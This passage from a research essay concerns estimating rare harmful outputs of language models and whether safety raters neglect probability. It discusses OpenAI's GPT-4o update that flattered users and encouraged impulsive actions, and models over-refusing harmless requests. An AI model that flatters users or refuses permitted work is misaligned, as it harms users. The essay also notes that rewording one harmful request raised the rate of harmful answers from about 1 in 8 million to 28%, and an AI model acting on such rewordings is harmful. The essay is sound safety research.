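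Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less work than sampling and judging many answers. They never tested a deployment more than about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, so forecasting for a billion prompts would require extrapolating much further. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but attackers adapt their prompts over time.

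Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without using any jailbreaks. First they generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

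| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI grader decided which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate one will make some mistakes in 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have at least one harmful answer. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest the grader was more accurate than that, at least on those models' answers.

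Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model and then corrected for the change:

$$\text{estimated probability} = \text{average of } h(y) \times \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here *h* is 1 if output *y* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, *p* is the output's probability under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the altered one. Suppose 250 of 500 answers sampled from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful answer was 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Their *p*/*q* ratios add up to 250/5,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of finding no harmful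 ones.

In tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

They also found that small changes in wording can change the failure rate enormously. By their estimate, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million tries. An AI model then reworded the request in 25 ways, and the riskiest version got a harmful answer 28% of the time. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate.

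Models that refuse the same requests can also differ widely in their risk of giving a harmful answer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found that four small open models all refused the same 100 harmful requests, although the estimated probability of a harmful answer ranged from about 0.2% to 21% across the models.

These estimates are inexact, so it matters whether they tend to be too high or too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, an event with a 1 in a million chance might consist of six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened.

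In tests on very small models, this method was usually the best when overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad. When underestimates counted as much worse, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. Parulekar and Liu conclude that overestimating may be preferable when checking for catastrophic risks but causes false alarms elsewhere. One could defend a cautious rater in the same way. However, Parulekar and Liu measured how far their methods overestimate, and nobody has done this for raters.

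### The GPT-4o update

A harm can also get too little weight when the behaviour that causes it is common, because most people like the behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with a GPT-4o update that the company finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

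OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Before launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because users had responded well. Two days after the rollout, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI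 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

This is a real example of a common, mild preference outweighing a less common harm. A thumbs-up from someone who enjoyed a compliment counts as much as a thumbs-down from someone the model encouraged to do something reckless. The second person may also give a thumbs-up, since being agreed with is pleasant at the time, and then the ratings don't record the harm. The reward model ranks outputs by how often they win (the Borda count), so more ratings of this kind would not help.

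OpenAI didn't report how many people the update harmed, and the update changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. But it does show that a model can get good average feedback and still have a serious fault.

### Users in crisis

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. The percentages below come from that report. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, the figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

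| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The groups overlap. The share of messages about suicide includes indirect signs, but the share of users doesn't. These figures also count people at risk, not failures by the model. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the users in the first row, that would affect 12,000 people a week.

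Ordinary testing would probably miss a failure like this. In a random sample of 10,000 messages, about 5 would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model responded badly to 1% of such messages, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of containing a bad response. The failure would also barely change user ratings. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 with signs of suicidal planning, and if all 15 changed their rating from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by just 0.15 percentage points.

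Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly. Suppose 0.05% of messages show a sign of crisis, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 0.145% of messages, nearly three times the true share, and most of the flagged messages would be harmless.

To address this, OpenAI built tests from unusually difficult cases instead of relying on typical conversations alone. It also consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses or rated the model's. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% after an update to GPT-5. OpenAI also estimates that bad responses in real conversations about these subjects fell by 65%.

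The company measured the results of its own training, and clinicians who rated the same response agreed only 71–77% of the time. Still, this is a good example of why developers oversample rare failures. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also describes cases where the company's safeguards failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, which is the opposite of the error that made models refuse harmless requests.

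### Choosing to weight the worst outcomes more heavily

Some researchers propose giving the worst outcomes extra weight on purpose. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. If α is 100%, this is the ordinary average. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the single worst outcome. Suppose model A gains 1 unit in 999 of 1,000 uses and loses 200 units in the other, while model B always gains 0.7:

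| Share of outcomes counted (α) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10% | −1.01 | 0.70 |
| 1% | −19.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | −200 | 0.70 |

Model A is better on average, but B is better by the other three measures.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for CVaR over limits on average harm because an average lets good outputs make up for bad ones. Averaging is reasonable when the harm is limited and can be repaired, but it is harder to justify when one failure could end the benefits or when many failures could happen together.

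Uncertainty about failure rates is another reason for caution, but it doesn't require CVaR. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a failure rate is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million, so a developer who uses expected value correctly will already give the failure about 11 times as much weight as one who uses only the most likely rate.

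Weighting the worst outcomes doesn't always reduce average performance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* reports results for a 70-million-parameter model trained with different values of α on three tasks. Higher scores are better, but scores on different tasks aren't comparable:

| Task | Outcomes measured | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
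| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Writing positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Writing positive film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the worst outcomes on every task and lowered the broader score only for film reviews, where results varied a lot between runs. However, the model was tiny, and the worst 20% of outputs is a very different target from a one-in-a-million failure. Collecting just 100 of the worst one-in-a-million outputs to estimate their average would take 100 million ordinary samples.

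It is also unclear how often averages hide a bad tail. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had AI graders score 11 models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts, then compared each model's overall average with its average over the worst 5% (CVaR). They stress how much the models differ in the tail, but the two measures rank the models in the same order except for one swap between neighbours. The worst 5% is about 45 prompts, so CVaR might still miss much rarer failures.

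The main objection to CVaR is that, as α gets very small, only the worst imaginable case matters. The rule then no longer depends on how likely that case is, so it amounts to probability neglect. It may not even lead to caution. Someone who gets the painkiller answer could take a fatal overdose, but so could someone who gets a refusal and guesses the dose. The worst outcomes are equally bad, so a rule based only on them gives no reason to prefer answering or refusing. In practice, people who reason this way tend to imagine the worst case for the answer and forget the worst case for the refusal.

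Searching for bad cases makes this problem worse. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. If a developer counts those failures among the worst 1% of outcomes without estimating how often they happen, their weight depends on how hard someone searched.

A developer can limit this problem by keeping α well above zero and using a smaller value only where failures are especially serious. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* suggests small values for medical and legal advice and larger ones for casual conversation and creative writing, and describes a way to change α without retraining the model. The developer still has to decide how much average benefit to give up to protect against the worst outcomes, but the choice is explicit, so other people can dispute it.

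## Ways to put likelihood back into the ratings

A developer who has decided how heavily to weight the worst outcomes still needs to know how likely they are, and ordinary ratings don't include that estimate. Low quantiles, graded ratings and reweighted data change how training uses the ratings, but they can't supply a likelihood that the rater never considered. Several other methods try to bring likelihood into the judgement, or to give less weight to judgements that seem to have been made without it.

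### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models to sort risky prompts into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked for the same circuit details for igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the more technical version in full and refused the blunter one. The wording is some evidence of who is asking, but the information was equally dangerous both times.

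Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, scores the output instead of sorting the prompt. One reward model scores how safe the output is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full answer to a risky question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.45. An answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Bai and colleagues' early models could score well on red-team prompts just by refusing, but this formula would have given those refusals very little reward.

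Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training and comparing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on openly malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale, because it explained risks and suggested alternatives. Its safe responses to other prompts were only slightly more helpful.

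Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

| Models compared | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, safe completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. These results show that a developer can reduce refusals without making a model less safe overall, but not that the model responds correctly to how likely a harm is, because likelihood affects the reward only indirectly. The safety score measures how well an output follows OpenAI's written policy. For illegal activity, what the policy allows depends on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is one part of how likely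 the harm is.

Yuan and colleagues considered likelihood when they measured how bad the remaining failures were. An AI grader put each response on a four-level scale that combines severity and likelihood. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were in the top two levels, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But they used this scale only for evaluation, not in the reward.

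The scale is also ambiguous in exactly the cases where probability neglect matters. A harm counts as negligible if its likelihood is extremely low, and as high if its worst case is severe. A fatal overdose with a chance of 1 in 10 million fits both descriptions. The grader's instructions don't resolve this, because they list likelihood and severity as separate steps but give no rule for combining them into a final level.

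### Separate scales for likelihood and severity

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score the likelihood and severity of harm from 1 to 7, along with the adequacy of any safeguards in the response, before giving an overall safety score. The responses were answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to ordinary questions about health and money. The grader scored each response once for a generic user and again for particular users, whose profiles came from people with experience in healthcare or financial advice.

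Likelihood can depend heavily on the user. Advice on getting in shape for a big event may suit a healthy runner but endanger a teenager who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Kempermann and colleagues report these average safety scores, where 7 is safest and each range covers the three models:

| User | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
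| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

Some of the difference may come from the grader's instructions. They allowed it to score a response one point lower for a highly vulnerable user than the other scores implied, and one point higher for a user with low vulnerability. That reduction could account for about half of the two-point drop between the generic and the most vulnerable users. The researchers didn't check the grader against human experts.

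The rule for combining the scores is a bigger problem. It sets the overall score at 2 or 3 whenever likelihood is at least 5 *or* severity is at least 6, though good safeguards can add a point. A possible death is severe enough to trigger this rule by itself, so the grader would treat the painkiller answer as unsafe whether the chance of an overdose was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

A seven-point scale is also too coarse for small risks. In the painkiller example, refusing is right at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and wrong at 1 in 100,000, but a rater would probably rate both risks 1 or 2. A scale in powers of ten would separate them. The answers might still be unreliable, because raters in the *Farsight* study agreed about likelihood only slightly more than chance would predict.

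### Imagining everyone who might send the message

A rater who knows nothing about a particular user may still have a reasonable idea of who sends that kind of message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Claude should look for the best response to all of them, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

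Anthropic gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can answer. It should be more hesitant if the person asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

The reasoning amounts to calculating an average over the different kinds of sender:

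$$\text{value of answering} = \sum_{\text{kinds of sender}} \text{share} \times (\text{benefit} - \text{harm likelihood} \times \text{severity})$$

Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit if the sender is innocent and does 50 units of expected harm if the sender is malicious. If 5 of 1,000 senders are malicious, answering everyone is worth 995 − 250 = 745 units. If the wording suggests that 300 are malicious, the total is 700 − 15,000 = −14,300. Answering stops being worthwhile when about 20 in 1,000 senders are malicious.

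Anthropic also considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the result to harm others. Refusing at one in a million is consistent with expected value if the harm is more than about a million times as large as the benefit to one user, so it is not necessarily probability neglect. Other tasks are acceptable even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Anthropic lists the probability of harm among the things Claude should weigh, and warns Claude against assuming that an unhelpful response is automatically safe. The word "could" in the refusal threshold is a weakness, since many people who are able to misuse an answer have no intention of doing so.

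The method also shows when one response shouldn't go to everyone. Suppose the painkiller answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an overdose for the 2% of people who ask while in crisis, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance for the rest. The average is about 1 in 48,000, well below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so answering is right. But if someone mentions wanting to die, the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000, and Claude should respond differently.

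According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much the 1,000-user exercise changes those rankings.

The exercise could fail for very rare harms because a crowd of 1,000 is too small. If one person in a million would cause harm, the crowd would contain an average of 0.001 such people, so a rater who includes one overstates the risk a thousandfold. The exercise could also fail because picturing individuals can be more frightening than reading a percentage. In a study published in 2000 by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those who read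 that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

### Listing harms and benefits

Instead of picturing the senders, a rater could write down what an answer might lead to. SafetyAnalyst, the system that Li and colleagues built, has language models do this for everyone a helpful answer might affect. The models list benefits as well as harms, and mark the likelihood of each effect as low, medium or high. A formula then combines the effects:

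$$\text{harmfulness} = \sum_{\text{effects}} \pm\, w_{\text{action}} \times w_{\text{likelihood}} \times w_{\text{severity}} \times w_{\text{timing}}$$

Harmful effects add to the total and beneficial ones subtract from it. For a question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide, a model listed brief distress for the user as an unlikely, minor harm and accurate information as a very likely benefit. A system that reacted to the word "genocide" might have refused to answer.

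Li and colleagues tested how well SafetyAnalyst classified prompts as harmful or safe, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms (100 is perfect). SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the other specialised systems. GPT-4 scored 81.6 when asked directly for a classification, so listing the consequences made the reasons visible but didn't improve on a strong model's direct judgement. SafetyAnalyst also took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard.

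When the researchers removed different kinds of information, they found likelihood contributed more to the classifications than severity or immediacy. But the "low" label, which gets almost no weight, could cover both 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million, so a small chance of a catastrophe would hardly affect the total.

The weights also give a benefit 7.59% as much weight as an equal harm, so it takes about 13 such benefits to offset one harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels they fitted the weights to may have undervalued helpfulness. And because the formula adds up every effect, a model can raise the total by listing more harms. It listed more than ten affected people or groups per prompt on average, so it has many opportunities to do this.

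SafetyAnalyst's likelihoods are still guesses by a language model. Most of the 126 people who reviewed a sample found them plausible, but that doesn't make them accurate. The system only classifies prompts, and Li and colleagues didn't use its scores to train a chatbot.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

A developer could also try to correct the ratings after collecting them. In the method that Horter and colleagues tested, an AI grader estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced a preference. The preference then gets the weight

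$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight is one half and *k* sets how sharply it falls. On their larger dataset, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30. A preference with a 30% chance of being biased therefore has a weight of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance has a weight of 0.05. In training, the researchers multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by this weight, so a suspect preference hardly changes the scores.

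No human rated anything in this experiment. For each question, Horter and colleagues usually marked the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the unbiased one. After training, they measured how often the model chose the unbiased answer:

| Biased labels for each unbiased label | Standard training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
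| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Afterward it chose that answer only 1.8% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels favoured it, which shows how training can exaggerate a bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a three-to-one majority produces a score gap of about 1.1 points. With the β of 0.04 used here, a fully trained policy would choose the higher-scoring answer practically every time. A bias that affects most raters but not all of them can therefore determine nearly all of the policy's choices.

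The correction worked only when the AI grader could detect the bias. The corrected model did over 80 percentage points better than the standard one on the 21 kinds of bias that the grader identified with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point better on the four kinds where the grader's accuracy was below 55%.

Neither of the two datasets Horter and colleagues used seems to cover probability neglect. The larger one comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which ranked 188 known biases by how often management publications mention them and kept 30, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. Horter and colleagues used all of these except stereotyping, leaving 29.

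Probability neglect would probably be harder to detect than most of the biases tested. In the painkiller example, preferring the refusal is correct if the chance of an overdose is 1 in 1,000 and a mistake if it is 1 in 100,000, but the prompt and outputs look the same in both cases. The grader would need to know the likelihood to tell whether the rater had neglected it. If it treated every preference for refusal as suspect, it would also discard justified warnings. And if all the raters neglected likelihood, there would be no unbiased labels to learn from.

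### Whether AI graders share the problem

Nearly all of these methods rely on AI graders, which developers already use for most comparisons. An AI grader doesn't need to feel dread, and it can multiply likelihood by severity if it has both. But it will also follow a bad rule consistently. A grader that followed the instructions from *Safe for Whom?* exactly would neglect likelihood whenever the harm was severe.

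A grader may also have learned human habits from its training data. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicts how language models make risky choices, and that the wording of the scenario matters. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of cases. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Itzhak and colleagues used the same 30 biases and traced models' biases mainly to pretraining, so changing how a developer collects ratings might not remove them.

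*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that versions of prospect theory best described how eight of nine models chose between gambles. When a gamble and a guaranteed payment had the same expected value, most models took the gamble only 11–38% of the time. But the models were much less averse to losses than people are. People usually weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, while the models weighed it 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily.

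A good fit to prospect theory doesn't prove that a model overweights small probabilities, because the theory also allows for distortions in how people value money. Overweighting depends on γ, the parameter that sets the curve of the probability weighting function. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) estimates γ when comparing conversational models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and reports that their risky choices differ. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) argues that models' decisions are unstable under uncertainty. A developer therefore can't assume that one value of γ applies to every grader, or even to the same grader in different situations. Choices about money are also a poor guide to how a grader would treat a frightening harm.

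Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared AI graders with people on actual safety judgements. Trained annotators labelled 1,250 prompts and the responses to them for four kinds of harm: hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. GPT-5 then applied a written rubric to the same texts:

| What GPT-5 graded | Share of its harm labels that people agreed with | Share of people's harm labels that it found |
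|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 82.0% | 91.7% |
| Responses | 23.1% | 47.9% |

The grader made 233 false alarms on responses, missed 76 harms, and got the level of severity wrong in another 20 cases. AI models that classified the errors attributed 43.5% of them to a reaction to particular words and 47.1% to educational or explanatory content. Adding examples to the grader's instructions didn't solve the problem.

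These false alarms are more like the refusal to "kill" a Linux process than like probability neglect. The labels covered only severity, so neither the annotators nor the grader had to judge how likely a harm was. The annotators could have neglected probability, and a grader that did the same would have agreed with them.

Harmful responses were also rare in this data, which increases the share of warnings that are false alarms. People judged responses harmful only about 3% of the time, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. The problem could be far greater in ordinary use. If 1 response in 10,000 were harmful and the grader's error rates stayed the same, only about 1 in 1,000 of its warnings would be right. A developer who penalised every flagged response would mostly train the model to avoid harmless ones.

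### A direct test of raters and reward models

None of this work shows whether human raters neglect probability when they compare outputs. An experiment could test this by giving raters the same pairs of outputs and independently varying the stated likelihood of harm and how vividly the harm is described.

Each pair would contain a useful answer and a refusal, such as the two replies to the painkiller question. A note beside them would state how many of the people who receive the answer would suffer a particular harm because of it: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The note would describe the harm either plainly, as a fatal overdose, or vividly, with details of the patient's last days. This makes six versions of each pair. Each rater would see only one version of any given pair, but all six kinds of note during the experiment.

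The researchers would also need to know how bad each rater thinks the harm is. They could ask how many useful answers the rater would give up to prevent one overdose that was otherwise certain to happen. Pachur and colleagues did something similar when they asked students to put a price on each side effect. With that number, the researchers could distinguish neglect from a strong but consistent aversion to harm:

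| Rater | Useful answers worth giving up to prevent one overdose | Choice at 1 in 1,000 | Choice at 1 in 100,000 | Choice at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by expected value | 10,000 | Refusal | Answer | Answer |
| Weights probabilities with γ = 0.69 | 10,000 | Refusal | Refusal | Answer |
| Consistent but more averse to harm | 1 million | Refusal | Refusal | Answer |
| Neglects probability | 10,000 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

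The two middle raters make identical choices, so they can be distinguished only by asking about certain harm. Asking that question with both descriptions would also address a weakness of the arsenic study, in which the vivid wording may have made people think they were paying to avoid a worse death. If vividness only makes the overdose seem worse, raters will require a lower likelihood before they accept the answer, but they will still respond to likelihood. If vividness causes neglect, their choices at the three likelihoods will become more alike.

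Stating a likelihood may prompt raters to think about it, so the experiment could underestimate neglect in ordinary rating work. A comparison group should therefore see the notes without numbers. Another group could score likelihood and severity separately before choosing, to test whether separate scales help. The researchers could also give the same notes to AI graders. Given the evidence of choice blindness, the researchers should rely on raters' choices rather than their explanations, and ask at the end whether raters believed the numbers.

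The researchers could next train a separate reward model on each of the six sets of choices. All six would start from the same model and be trained on the same prompts and outputs but not the notes, just as reward models normally aren't trained on what raters were thinking. Any consistent difference in their scores would come from the raters' choices. The researchers could then use each reward model to train a policy, keeping β the same for all six.

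Suppose that with plain descriptions, raters choose the refusal 73% of the time at 1 in 1,000 and 27% of the time at 1 in 100,000. With vivid descriptions, they choose it 73% and 70% of the time. If the starting model refuses 10% of the time and β is 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

| Description | Stated likelihood | Refusal's lead in score | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
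| Plain | 1 in 1,000 | +1.0 | 45% |
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 1.5% |
| Vivid | 1 in 1,000 | +1.0 | 45% |
| Vivid | 1 in 100,000 | +0.85 | 38% |

In this example, a hundredfold drop in risk nearly eliminates refusals when the description is plain but barely reduces them when it is vivid. The researchers would then test the policies on new requests, with independent estimates of how likely each harm is, to see whether the extra caution extends beyond the training prompts.

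The experiment would not have to be very large. About 3,500 comparisons per condition, or 21,000 for all six, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 73% against 70%. The total is half the number Bai and colleagues used to train a single reward model in their data-mix experiment. At a dollar each, the lowest price Lambert gives for a human preference, the comparisons would cost $21,000.
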